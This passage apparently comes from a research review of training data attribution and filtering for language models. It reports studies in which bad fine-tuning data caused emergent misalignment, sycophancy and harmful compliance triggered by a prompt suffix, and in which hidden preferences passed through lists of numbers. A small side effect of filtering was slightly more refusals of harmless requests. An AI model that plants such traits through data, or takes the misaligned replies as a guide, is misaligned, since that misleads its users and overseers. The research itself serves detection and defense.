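| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Modeling the right optimizer raised every figure by at least 70%. In a small digit network, Deng and colleagues found that most of the remaining error came from the linear estimate of how the parameters change, and that this error grew with the learning rate and the number of remaining training steps. Their figures are not directly comparable with MAGIC's, because they did not test MAGIC and removing one example has a far smaller effect than removing 1% of the data. But the results suggest that exact scores are easiest to get for short fine-tuning with a low learning rate, as in the language-model tests where MAGIC did best.

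### Training from scratch

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Half the training text came from the web, and the other half was synthetic text in four forms: worked examples, single facts such as "88 × 2 = 176", procedures written out in words, and short pieces of code. The models trained on problems that multiply and then add, and were tested on 200 problems that add and then multiply.

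The calculation failed when it covered the whole training run of an 86-million-parameter model. The gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with every step backward. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% multiplies it by about 10⁵³, and standard 32-bit floating-point numbers only go up to about 10³⁸. Almost 45% of the scores were not finite. Clipping the gradient made them finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another. Neither was distinguishable from chance, though each rested on only 12 retrained models.

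Influence scores predicted retraining much better over short stretches of training. In a larger, 152-million-parameter model, Lee and colleagues attributed four stretches of 100 steps each: before the skill appeared, as it appeared, as it formed, and once the model had it. The median LDS was at least 0.99 in three of them and at least 0.86 in the one where the skill first appeared. A plain product of gradients at one checkpoint had an LDS near zero on the same retrained models. In the smaller model, the predictions lost their accuracy when a stretch was extended to 400 steps, but the batch size also changed, so the length may not be the only cause.

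An explanation of one run may not hold for another. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, the correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Each ranking predicted the result of retraining only for its own run. The same kinds of text did stand out across runs, however. Worked examples and single facts were two to three times as common among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the training data as a whole.

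This matters for forecasting because developers would like to use a small model to predict how a large one will respond to its data. The two model sizes in this study differed in too many other ways to test that directly. But if the ranking of individual texts does not hold across random seeds, it is unlikely to hold across model sizes. Conclusions about whole categories of text are more likely to hold across sizes.

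### Large removals and changes in behavior

Lee and colleagues also deleted whole kinds of text from the training data. They started from the point where the skill was first appearing and trained the 152-million-parameter model for eight passes over 25,600 blocks, leaving out 3,200 blocks of one kind.

| Text deleted | Problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Procedures in words | 144 |
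| Code | 139 |
| Single facts | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

The average score of the worked examples was close to zero because helpful and harmful blocks canceled out. Adding up the scores would have predicted little effect from deleting all the worked examples, yet the model retrained without them never learned the arithmetic. The spread of the scores was more informative than their sum, because the kinds of text with the most extreme scores were also the ones whose deletion raised the loss most. There were only four kinds to rank, so this agreement could be luck. The worked examples also had the same format as the test, so the retrained model may have failed to learn the format as well as the arithmetic.

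Influence scores for one stage of training can also miss what earlier stages contributed. Lee and colleagues pretrained one 86-million-parameter model on code and another on web text, then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The model pretrained on code solved 130 of the 200 problems, and the one pretrained on web text solved 26. MAGIC's influence scores for part of the arithmetic stage had an LDS above 0.99 in each model, but they cannot explain this difference, which came from the pretraining data. Scores for fine-tuning data could likewise fail to explain why the same fine-tuning brings out a disposition easily in one pretrained model and barely at all in another.

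An accurate prediction of loss can also fail to predict behavior. Suppose a model always gives its most likely answer, and the only choice is between flattery and frankness. If the probability of flattery rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the loss on the flattering answer falls by only 0.04, but the behavior reverses. A rise from 0.60 to 0.95 lowers the loss by 0.46 without changing the behavior. When Lee and colleagues removed data from short stretches of training before the 86-million-parameter model had learned the skill, MAGIC predicted the changes in loss even though the number of solved problems hardly changed. Behavior changes less abruptly when replies are sampled at random, but the loss on a single reply is still a poor guide to how often a model will flatter across thousands of conversations.

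*DATE-LM* tests decisions instead of predicted losses. In one task, it mixes fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless ones, fine-tunes models on the mixture, and checks whether attribution methods rank the unsafe examples first. A harder version adds examples in which a model refuses an unsafe request. The table gives the average precision for Llama 3.2 1B (1 is a perfect ranking). LESS is a form of gradient similarity adapted to the Adam optimizer, and WildGuard is a classifier trained to recognize unsafe text.

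| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| LESS | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Representation similarity | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| WildGuard | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The attribution methods often misidentified refusals as unsafe examples, because both concern the same dangerous subjects. A developer who deleted the top-ranked texts could remove some of the data that teach the model to refuse. Even so, retraining without the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest made models safer. No method was best at every task in *DATE-LM*. In its tests of choosing pretraining data, a simple classifier of educational quality matched or beat gradient similarity with about a tenth of the computation. Attribution did better at tracing facts once *DATE-LM* replaced names in the supporting documents with false ones, so that matching words no longer revealed the answer. EK-FAC then placed 49% of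 the supporting documents for Llama 3.2 1B in its top 50, compared with 24% for keyword search.

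## Choosing pretraining and fine-tuning data by influence

Data selection tests whether attribution scores can predict, before a model is trained, how well it will perform. Researchers score each candidate text by how much it should help with a target task, train a new model on the texts with the best scores, and compare it with a model trained on the same amount of randomly chosen data. If the new model does no better, the prediction has failed. In tests of the linear datamodeling score (LDS), by contrast, the scores usually come from a model that has already trained on the texts being scored.

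Selection also changes the data drastically, whereas the influence formula describes small changes in the weights of training examples. Keeping the best 5% of a pool means deleting the other 95%. Most of these tests measure general ability on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) rather than the suppression of unwanted behavior.

### LESS

In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) chose fine-tuning data from a pool of about 270,000 instructions and responses. They aimed to improve a model at one target task, for which they had between 9 and 285 examples.

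Like TracIn, LESS compares the gradients of a query q and an example z at several checkpoints. But it replaces the example's gradient with Γ(z, θ), the update that the Adam optimizer would make, and ignores the length of both vectors. The score is

Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(∇L(q, θᵢ), Γ(z, θᵢ))

where θᵢ are the parameters after the i-th pass through the data and ηᵢ is the average learning rate during that pass.

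This is circular, because the later parameters depend on which data the researchers select. Xia and colleagues therefore trained an adapter on a random 5% of the pool for four passes and calculated every score from its four checkpoints. They used random projection to reduce each gradient to 8,192 numbers, then kept the highest-scoring 5% of the pool. Some newer methods update the scores during training. *OptiSelect* (2026) describes one called OPUS, which selects examples at every step of pretraining and takes the optimizer into account.

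The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B. MMLU tests general knowledge, TydiQA tests reading comprehension in several languages, and BBH tests difficult reasoning. DSIR selects data by matching the frequencies of words and short phrases in the target examples.

| Fine-tuning data | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| BM25, 5% | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 |
| DSIR, 5% | 46.1 | 44.5 | 36.8 |
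| Representation similarity, 5% | 45.0 | 46.8 | 36.7 |
| LESS, 5% | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| Whole pool | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |

Xia and colleagues repeated the comparison with random data on Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. Across the three models and three tasks, LESS beat random data by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and it beat training on the whole pool in five of the nine cases. But on MMLU, both Llama 2 13B and Mistral scored higher without fine-tuning than with the data LESS selected, so beating random data doesn't always mean that the selected data helped.

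LESS's results depended on the quality of its influence scores. With scores from the original Llama 2 7B, before any warm-up training, the average result over the three tasks was 46.2, about the same as for random data. It was 49.3 after warm-up on 5% of the pool and 50.5 after warm-up on all of it. Ignoring gradient length was also essential. When gradient length was included, LESS chose very short examples, averaging 11 tokens for MMLU compared with 105 in random data, and its results on TydiQA and BBH fell slightly below random selection.

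LESS is only loosely related to the influence function. It does not use the Hessian, and Xia and colleagues acknowledge that it can predict the effect of one training step at a time but not how a full training run would have turned out without a given example. Its success therefore supports gradient-based scores in general, not the inverse-Hessian formula.

### DsDm

In *DsDm*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) applied data selection to pretraining. They used a linear datamodel, which predicts the loss on a target task by adding up a weight for each training text, just as the LDS adds up attribution scores. The best set of k texts is therefore the k with the lowest weights. Fitting such a model directly would require training thousands of language models on different subsets, so they instead estimated the weights with TRAK, using four models with 125 million parameters, and averaged them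 over the target examples. They selected from C4, a cleaned collection of web text, which they cut into 217 million pieces of 1,024 tokens.

They first selected data for one task at a time and trained 125-million-parameter models on it. On all four tasks, these models matched a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on randomly selected data with ten times the compute. Selecting data with DSIR or with a classifier trained to recognize text like the target examples did not consistently beat random selection.

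The researchers also varied how much of the pool they kept. Performance fell as they added lower-ranked texts, which is expected if the ranking is informative. For SQuAD, a reading comprehension task, training on the texts that DsDm ranked worst gave poorer results than training on random ones. These results are better evidence than a single comparison with random data because they test both ends of the ranking.

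To improve general ability, Engstrom and colleagues selected data for three tasks together: SQuAD, Jeopardy trivia questions, and LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. They then trained larger models on this data and tested them on 15 other benchmarks. The averages below are for the 1.3-billion-parameter models and a larger model for comparison.

| Selection method | Average accuracy |
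|---|---|
| DsDm | 38.3% |
| Random | 36.3% |
| Removal of near-duplicates | 36.4% |
| Classifier for high-quality text | 35.6% |
| DSIR, matching high-quality text | 35.2% |
| Random, 1.8 billion parameters and twice the compute | 38.3% |

The two-point gain was equivalent to doubling the compute, but it was uneven across tasks. Accuracy on questions about news articles rose from 7.5% to 15.6%, while accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, fell from 44.9% to 42.3%. Which abilities improved depended on the target tasks. The largest gains were in reading comprehension and world knowledge, which SQuAD and Jeopardy test. When Engstrom and colleagues selected data for LAMBADA alone, world knowledge was worse than with randomly selected data.

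A person reading the selected texts could not have told how useful they were. DsDm's selections for Jeopardy included passages that looked like nonsense, and its selections for SQuAD included a sofa advertisement with a question for the reader. Some of the texts it ranked worst for SQuAD contained questions and answers.

### Comparisons with simpler selectors

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, tested whether selection methods still work on pools as large as those developers use. They selected 10,000 fine-tuning examples for each of seven tasks, first from 200,000 candidates and then from 5.8 million, and trained Llama 2 7B on them. Their method, RDS+, is a form of representation similarity. It averages the model's internal activations over a text, giving later tokens more weight, and compares the result with the same average for a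 target example. The table gives scores averaged over the seven tasks.

| Selection method | 200,000 candidates | 5.8 million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| LESS | 44.2 | – |
| Separate text-embedding model (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

Ivison and colleagues did not run LESS on the larger pool because it requires computing gradients for every example at three checkpoints. By their formulas, LESS would take about 870 times as much compute as fine-tuning on the 10,000 selected examples, and RDS+ about 190 times as much. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (Yin and Rush, 2024) found that LESS beat the other methods when only training compute was counted. With selection compute included, LESS had to spread its gradient calculations over 20 tasks before it did better than plain fine-tuning.

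On the smaller pool, LESS compares better with RDS+ than it appears to from the averages. Nearly four-fifths of RDS+'s lead comes from a coding test with 148 problems, on which LESS scored 19.6 and RDS+ scored 31.8. Each score comes from a single run. LESS led by 5.2 points on TydiQA. Still, RDS+ at least matched the gradient-based LESS while using no gradients and much less computation.

Representation similarity had done worse than random data in Xia and colleagues' experiments. They used only the last token's activations, but that explains little of the difference from Ivison and colleagues' results, since a last-token version still averaged 45.4 in the latter's tests. The two groups also used the scores differently to select data. Ivison and colleagues went through the target examples in turn and took the best remaining candidate for each. Xia and colleagues ranked each candidate by its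 best score on any part of the task, which can let one part dominate.

In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) compared LESS, RDS+ and GTR using the same selection rule. For each method, they divided the candidates into ten bands, from most to least similar to the target examples, and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each band. With LESS, the loss on the target examples rose steadily from the most similar band to the least similar. With RDS+ and GTR, the relationship was weak or inconsistent, and the least similar band sometimes had the lowest loss.

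Lower loss did not reliably produce better answers. In four of the five tasks, the model trained on GTR's nearest band scored higher on the benchmark than the one trained on LESS's nearest band, even though its loss was much higher. When Nayak and colleagues selected larger datasets, random data often matched the selected data. With a different candidate pool, RDS+ and GTR matched or beat LESS on the benchmarks, although LESS still predicted the loss best. Gradient scores therefore predict loss, as they are designed to, but selecting data with them may not improve benchmark scores.

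### What a successful selection can show

A selected dataset can be useful even if most of the individual scores are badly wrong. Suppose the errors in the scores are ten times as large as the real differences between examples, so that scores and real effects have a correlation of only 0.1, and someone picks the 13,500 highest-scoring examples out of 270,000. If the errors and effects are normally distributed and the effects add up, the selected examples will be better than average by about 0.2 standard deviations. That is a tenth of what perfect scores would achieve, but with so many examples it is almost certain to be a real improvement, even though about 42% of the selected examples would be worse than the average candidate.

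This helps explain how TRAK could choose good pretraining data for DsDm despite doing badly at predicting individual training runs and tracing facts. Engstrom and colleagues averaged its scores over thousands of target examples and then selected millions of texts, which canceled out many of the errors. Someone who wants to know which texts led a model to flatter users cannot rely on errors canceling out, because the answer depends on the individual scores.

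Averaging does not help with errors that many examples share, such as LESS's bias toward short texts when its scores included gradient length. Selecting only high-scoring examples can also leave too little variety, a risk that *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) raises for code models. *DATE-LM* adds random noise to the scores before selecting pretraining data, which keeps the selection varied but makes it harder to tell how much the scores contributed.

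Influence-based selection may also succeed because it picks examples that resemble the target task in topic or format. For MMLU, LESS selected mostly examples from a collection rich in multiple-choice questions, and for BBH it selected mostly worked reasoning. Picking the right source might account for much of the gain, even if the ranking within each source were useless. A stricter control would use random examples from the same sources in the same proportions. The similarity can be subtler than shared words. For a Bengali reading comprehension question, BM25 and representation similarity selected Bengali texts for unrelated tasks, while LESS selected an English reading comprehension question, which is sensible but shows only that LESS matched the type of task.

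The evidence against topic similarity as an explanation is stronger for DsDm. Engstrom and colleagues gave DSIR and the classifier the same three target tasks, and neither beat random data. However, both methods compare only words and short phrases, so the result doesn't rule out more abstract similarity. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) selected 1,000 examples for each of 66 language tasks. All the methods except DSIR beat random data, and a learned representation did about as well as the gradient methods. Because so many different methods beat random data, this test cannot show which of them measured influence correctly.

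### Whether large models need filtered data

Data selection assumes that it is worth leaving out the lower-ranked texts. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) questioned this assumption for pretraining. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The loosest kept 50% of the tokens by dropping documents with few common English words, and the strictest kept 2.1% after several filters, including a quality classifier. They trained models with up to 1 billion parameters for many passes on each version and measured the loss on three other text collections.

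The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse on unfiltered data than on four of the five filtered versions, no matter how long it was trained. For models with 330 million parameters or more, unfiltered data eventually beat all five, and did so sooner the larger the model was. Even documents with their words in random order helped the larger models, perhaps because "France" and "Paris" still appear together in a shuffled sentence.

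Mohri and colleagues then compared unfiltered data with one of the stricter filters on samples of up to 10 billion tokens. Larger samples required more training before the unfiltered data outperformed the filtered data. They extrapolate that training on a full pool of 240 trillion tokens would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. With less compute, they expect filtering to remain important.

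This projection extends the results to a pool 24,000 times as large as any tested. Other studies disagree about the trend. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) also found that the best filter loosens as compute grows, from keeping the top 3% of documents toward keeping the top 10% or 30%, depending on the pool. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend after allowing for noise, and suggests that the other result depends on extrapolation.

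Mohri and colleagues showed that a text's value depends on the size of the model and the length of training. Shuffled documents, for example, made the smallest model worse but improved larger ones. The study tested general quality filters, not influence scores, so it doesn't show that LESS or DsDm would fail at larger scale. But DsDm computes its scores with 125-million-parameter models, and the data it selects improved models up to about ten times that size. A much larger model might benefit from texts scored as harmful to these small models.

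Low quality is also different from wrong information, and Mohri and colleagues expect wrong information to do harm at any scale. In a simplified theory of how a large model answers a question, they calculate how much a filter lowers the loss on the right answer:

improvement = −log(p + (1 − p) r)

Here p is the share of relevant training texts that support the right answer, and r is the fraction of misleading texts the filter keeps divided by the fraction of supporting texts it keeps. A filter that removes only the misleading texts has r = 0. It lowers the loss by 0.69 if half the relevant texts are misleading, but by only 0.05 if 5% are. A strict filter that keeps 2% of the misleading texts and 1% of the supporting ones has r = 2 and makes the answer worse. For questions in four academic subjects, Mohri and colleagues found at least ten times as many supporting documents as contradicting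 ones in Common Crawl, which leaves little for a filter to improve.

Influence scores might still help find the misleading texts, because such texts can be well written and on topic. Engstrom and colleagues compare the question-and-answer texts that DsDm ranked worst to mislabeled examples, and think that leaving out those texts may partly explain DsDm's success.

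## Filtering data to remove a behavioral disposition, 2025 to 2026

Researchers can use attribution scores to select texts that should improve a model at some task, or to remove texts that should give it an unwanted tendency. To test removal, they retrain the model without those texts and measure how often it still shows the tendency. A developer tracing flattery or deception to training data would do something similar. Since 2025, several groups have tried this on language models with up to 14 billion parameters, with results ranging from complete removal of the behavior to no effect.

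### Turning a tendency into a query

The influence formula works for any query f that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. Most of the earlier studies used the log-probability of a single output. A disposition shows up across many replies, so the simplest extension is to average over K examples of it:

f(θ) = (1/K) Σₖ log p(cₖ | pₖ; θ)

Here pₖ is a prompt and cₖ is a reply to it that shows the disposition. The query gradient is the average of the replies' gradients, so wording peculiar to one reply has little effect on it.

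Wording that all the replies share still affects the score. Suppose a gradient has two components, one for ordinary English and one for insults, and ignore the Hessian. If the average gradient of the toxic replies is (10, 1), a bland text with gradient (1, 0) scores 10, while an insulting text with gradient (0.2, 2) scores 4. Subtracting the average gradient of harmless replies, say (10, 0), leaves (0, 1), so the bland text scores 0 and the insulting text scores 2.

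*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) uses a more refined contrast. Another language model rates how well aligned each sampled reply is, and each question's average rating is subtracted so that good and bad replies count in opposite directions. The Bergson library then weights the replies' gradients by these adjusted ratings. Because the replies are random samples from the model, the weighted sum estimates the gradient of the model's average rating, so the query is close to the behavior itself.

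The other main approach uses the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as it processes a text. Researchers look for a direction v in which the activations for replies with the trait differ from those for replies without it. One way to find it is to train a probe, which is a linear classifier on the activations. The query is then

f_v(x) = v · a(x; θ)

where a(x; θ) are the activations for a text x at one layer. No particular wording is part of the target, but the scores are only as good as the match between v and the disposition.

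### Toxic language and IF-Guide

In *IF-Guide*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) used the averaged query to look for the sources of toxic language. They first had the model generate toxic replies, but these were too rare and too similar, so they instead took examples from a public collection and kept those that a toxicity classifier flagged.

The first attempt largely failed. The researchers trained Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of web text, scored every training example with EK-FAC, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of it lowered toxicity by 33% but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 21%.

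They then made several changes:

- They subtracted the average gradient of harmless replies, because the top-ranked documents were full of punctuation and common words such as "the".
- They scored each token separately, since a long document may contain only one toxic sentence.
- They ranked documents by how many high-scoring tokens they had and how high those scores were. Working down this ranking, they selected the high-scoring tokens and the neighbors on each side until they had 2% of all tokens.
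- They kept the selected tokens in the training data but penalized the model for predicting them.

The new training loss for a document is

−Σ log p(other tokens) + λ Σ log p(selected tokens)

with λ set to 1. The model still learns to predict the other tokens, while every selected token pushes it to lower that token's probability.

The table shows the results for Pythia-1B. To measure toxicity, Coalson and colleagues generated 25 replies to each prompt, took the classifier's highest score for each set of replies, and averaged these scores over prompts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a finished model on pairs of responses to favor one over the other. Reward-augmented decoding uses a second model to steer each reply as the first model writes it. The accuracy figures are for LAMBADA, the test of predicting a passage's last word.

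| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 18.7 | 50.9% |
| Removing texts with banned words | 0.458 | 18.5 | 49.8% |
| Removing texts the classifier flags | 0.375 | 18.6 | 49.1% |
| DPO | 0.437 | 19.1 | 54.4% |
| Reward-augmented decoding | 0.162 | – | 52.2% |
| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 22.2 | 46.4% |

IF-Guide reduced toxicity the most, but it also reduced fluency somewhat. The same classifier was used to pick the toxic queries and to measure the outcome, which could make the method look better than it is. However, IF-Guide also reduced toxicity more than the other methods when it was measured with a different classifier, designed to detect subtler toxicity such as stereotyping. The loss of fluency nearly disappeared when Coalson and colleagues applied the method to models that had already finished pretraining.

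The contribution of the influence scores to IF-Guide's success is harder to determine. The two filtering methods in the table replaced toxic text with clean text, while IF-Guide used toxic text, with a penalty, to teach the model what to avoid. A fairer test of the scores would apply the same penalty to the text that the classifier flags. One experiment also suggests that the penalty taught the model to suppress toxic language rather than kept it from learning such language. Coalson and colleagues argue that their models never form toxic representations, and toxic words did stay improbable at every layer. But when they subtracted a toxicity direction from the activations of an IF-Guide model, toxicity rose to its maximum, whereas the same change made the ordinary model less toxic.

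Coalson and colleagues found that scores from a small model worked about as well as scores from the model they were going to train, which is encouraging for forecasting. Across all the pairings they tried, the choice of scoring model changed toxicity by at most 0.044. Using Pythia-160M also cut the time to score a billion tokens from 145 hours to 7.5 hours.

Token-level filtering can shape a model's capabilities as well as its behavior. Earlier work had suggested that models trained on less toxic text are harder to align on toxic prompts, perhaps because a model needs to recognize toxic text to respond well to it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found the opposite for capabilities. Its filtered models generalized better from refusal training than an unfiltered model did.

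### Concept Influence

Kowal and colleagues replaced the query reply with a direction in activation space. In their method, Concept Influence, the estimated effect of giving more weight to a training text z is

−∇f_v(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where x is a test input and f_v(x) is the activation along v, as defined above. The rest is the ordinary influence function, and they use EK-FAC for the inverse Hessian.

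They also derived faster versions, starting from gradient similarity, which replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix. By the chain rule, each gradient passes through the activations, so the score becomes

−vᵀ J(x) J(z)ᵀ ∇ₐL(z)

Here J lists how each activation changes with each parameter, and ∇ₐL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. Kowal and colleagues also replace J(x)J(z)ᵀ with the identity matrix. This leaves the alignment between v and the change in activations that would lower the loss on z. Their projection difference method approximates that change as the difference between the activations for the training response and those for the model's own response to the same prompt. The fastest version, the vector filter, omits the model's own response and measures how strongly the training text activates v.

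On 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, projection difference took 142 and Concept Influence took 1,170. But the two faster methods omit J(x)J(z)ᵀ, the part of the formula that describes how training on one text changes the model's activations on another. Without it, the score is closer to representation similarity than to an influence function. Consistent with this, Concept Influence and its two shortcuts generally correlated more with each other than the shortcuts did with ordinary influence functions.

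### Emergent misalignment as a test case

Emergent misalignment can follow fine-tuning on insecure code or dangerous medical advice. It is convenient for testing attribution because the disposition is broad, but researchers know which examples produced it.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, medical misinformation, insecure code and wrong answers to arithmetic problems. A language model rated the fine-tuned models' replies for evil and for sycophancy. The researchers then ranked the training examples, removed those with the highest or lowest scores, and retrained.

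Removing the top-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait in every case, and Concept Influence consistently did better than ordinary influence functions. The two shortcuts were often competitive, but became unreliable when the training data was very different from the evaluation. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic mistakes.

Training on only the top-ranked 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more evil model than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, the full dataset gave an evil score of about 1%, and the selected subset gave a score roughly ten times as high. Some of this increase must come from the subset's higher proportion of bad examples, because when half the dataset is harmless, a good ranking puts mostly bad examples in the top fifth. The result therefore does not show that the method can distinguish bad examples with a strong effect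 on the model from those with a weak one.

Paulo and colleagues removed this ambiguity by using only bad examples. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, after which about 45% of its replies to a separate set of questions were misaligned. They then tried different ways of removing 20% of the data and retrained the model 12 times for each, varying the starting parameters and data order. They used WildGuard, the classifier of unsafe text, as the comparison.

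| Examples removed (20% of the data) | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | about 45% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The scores were informative about which bad examples mattered most, including in the middle of the ranking. When the researchers trained on a tenth of the data at a time, the most influential tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth, and the least influential tenth gave one about 20 points below. Recognizing bad examples also differed from knowing their effect. When the researchers mixed the bad advice with an equal amount of good advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly and EK-FAC less well, but filtering with EK-FAC changed the model's behavior at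 least as much.

Removing the most influential fifth of the examples did little to fix the problem, though, because a model trained on the remaining bad advice still gave misaligned replies 40% of the time. The examples may also differ partly in how well they teach the narrow task of giving bad career advice. A model trained on the least influential fifth gave such advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with 95% for a model trained on the full dataset.

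The rankings did not carry over well between models. Scores from different training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and some were negative for career and educational advice. Scores from another model still helped to filter OLMo's data, but usually less than OLMo's own scores did. This is a worse result for forecasting than Coalson and colleagues found for toxicity. One difference is that the effect of bad career advice on unrelated replies depends on how a particular model generalizes, whereas toxic words are toxic for any model.

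Paulo and colleagues also looked for what the influential examples had in common. Clearly wrong and overconfident advice tended to have higher influence scores, but selecting examples by these qualities changed the model less than selecting them by influence, so the researchers still could not explain why the influential examples mattered.

### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

In emergent misalignment experiments, researchers choose the bad data themselves. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, published in 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, studied a harmful behavior that arose in ordinary training. Before preference training, OLMo 2 7B refused a request to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterward it still refused the plain request, but it complied 95% of the time when the request ended with an instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

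The preference data consisted of 378,000 prompts, each with an accepted and a rejected response. To build a probe, Goodfire collected 150 prompts that triggered the behavior, subtracted the activations for the old model's refusal from those for the new model's harmful reply to each prompt, and averaged the differences. For each training pair, it then subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the accepted one. A pair ranked highly if its difference pointed in the same direction as the probe.

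They compared the probe with a version of LESS, a gradient-based data selection method, and with a language model that judged how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one. They tested each method's ranking by changing the data and repeating the preference training. The table gives the results for the probe-based methods on 120 requests from real users.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful replies |
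|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% |
| Swap accepted and rejected responses in the top 30,000 | 78% |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% |

The probe did better than LESS and the judge when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but worse than both when they removed the fewest. Once the probe was built, using it to score the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge. Removing pairs did not noticeably hurt the model's mathematics or instruction following, but made it slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

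Only the first row tests filtering by individual example. Swapping the responses teaches the model to refuse, so its greater effect doesn't show that the probe found more of the cause. Removing four source models discards much unrelated data. If all 20 models had contributed equally, removing four would eliminate more than a third of the pairs. The evidence in the data was also plain, because in the top-ranked pairs the accepted response complied with an offensive request and the rejected one refused. Goodfire's later project, *Predictive data debugging*, looks for such problems before any training.

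### Preferences hidden in numbers

A person or a classifier could have recognized most of the responsible data in these studies. Attribution would be more useful where neither could, as in subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to it. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) gave a model a preference for an animal and had it write lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, fine-tuned on those lists, often named that animal as its favorite.

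Researchers ranked the data by influence, trained models on the highest and lowest tenths, and divided the gap in preference between these models by the full effect of fine-tuning. When they scored individual tokens with EK-FAC, this ratio ranged from 0.25 to 1.30 across the nine combinations of model and animal. Scoring whole lists was much less reliable. It worked well for Qwen2.5-3B with dogs, where the top 30% of lists were enough to transmit the whole preference. On OLMo 3 7B, every method was close to useless for animals other than dogs.

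Gradient similarity did worse than EK-FAC and had no statistically significant effect in more than a third of the settings. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for why a method worked in one setting and failed in another, so a developer would need to retrain a model to know whether the filter had worked. Masking the tokens on which models with different preferences would have written different numbers worked best overall, but finding those tokens requires training such models, which requires some idea of what the hidden trait might be.

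### Seven ordinary behaviors in OLMo 3

Most of a chatbot's dispositions come from neither planted examples nor obvious faults in the data. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, tested whether filtering an ordinary fine-tuning dataset could remove behaviors it seemed to teach.

They started from OLMo 3 7B as it was after midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that concentrates on mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning. They fine-tuned it with an adapter on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of OLMo 3's own SFT data that kept the original balance of categories. They then chose seven behaviors that were more common after fine-tuning:

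- using bold text and similar formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning politically liberal
- giving answers favorable to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behavior, they wrote 100 questions and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the answers. They ranked all the training examples with four kinds of method:

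- EK-FAC estimated each example's influence on a set of target queries.
- A probe scored each example by how far its activations lay along the behavior's direction. Rosser and Lee trained it on responses that a larger OLMo model had written to show or avoid the behavior.
- An activation method measured how fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations on each example, and compared this with the shift on prompts that bring out the behavior.
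- A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each example and rated it from −5 to 5.

The researchers removed the top 10% or 25% of examples, repeated the fine-tuning, and compared the results with those from removing the same number at random. For six of the seven behaviors, no method had a clear advantage over random removal. With 10% removed, the filtered models behaved much like the unfiltered one.

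The result for validating feelings is especially surprising because only 50 examples, about 0.2% of the total, combined the word "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern". Rosser and Lee removed 2,500 examples at a time, yet the model told users that their feelings were valid just as often. The probe appeared to work for ethical frameworks, but the resulting model also scored like the midtrained one on every other behavior. This suggests that the fine-tuning had gone wrong, and that apparent success in a single retrained model can be misleading.

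For the behavior of presenting both sides, they also removed increasing amounts of data in the order the judge had ranked it. The behavior declined, but no faster than when they removed data at random.

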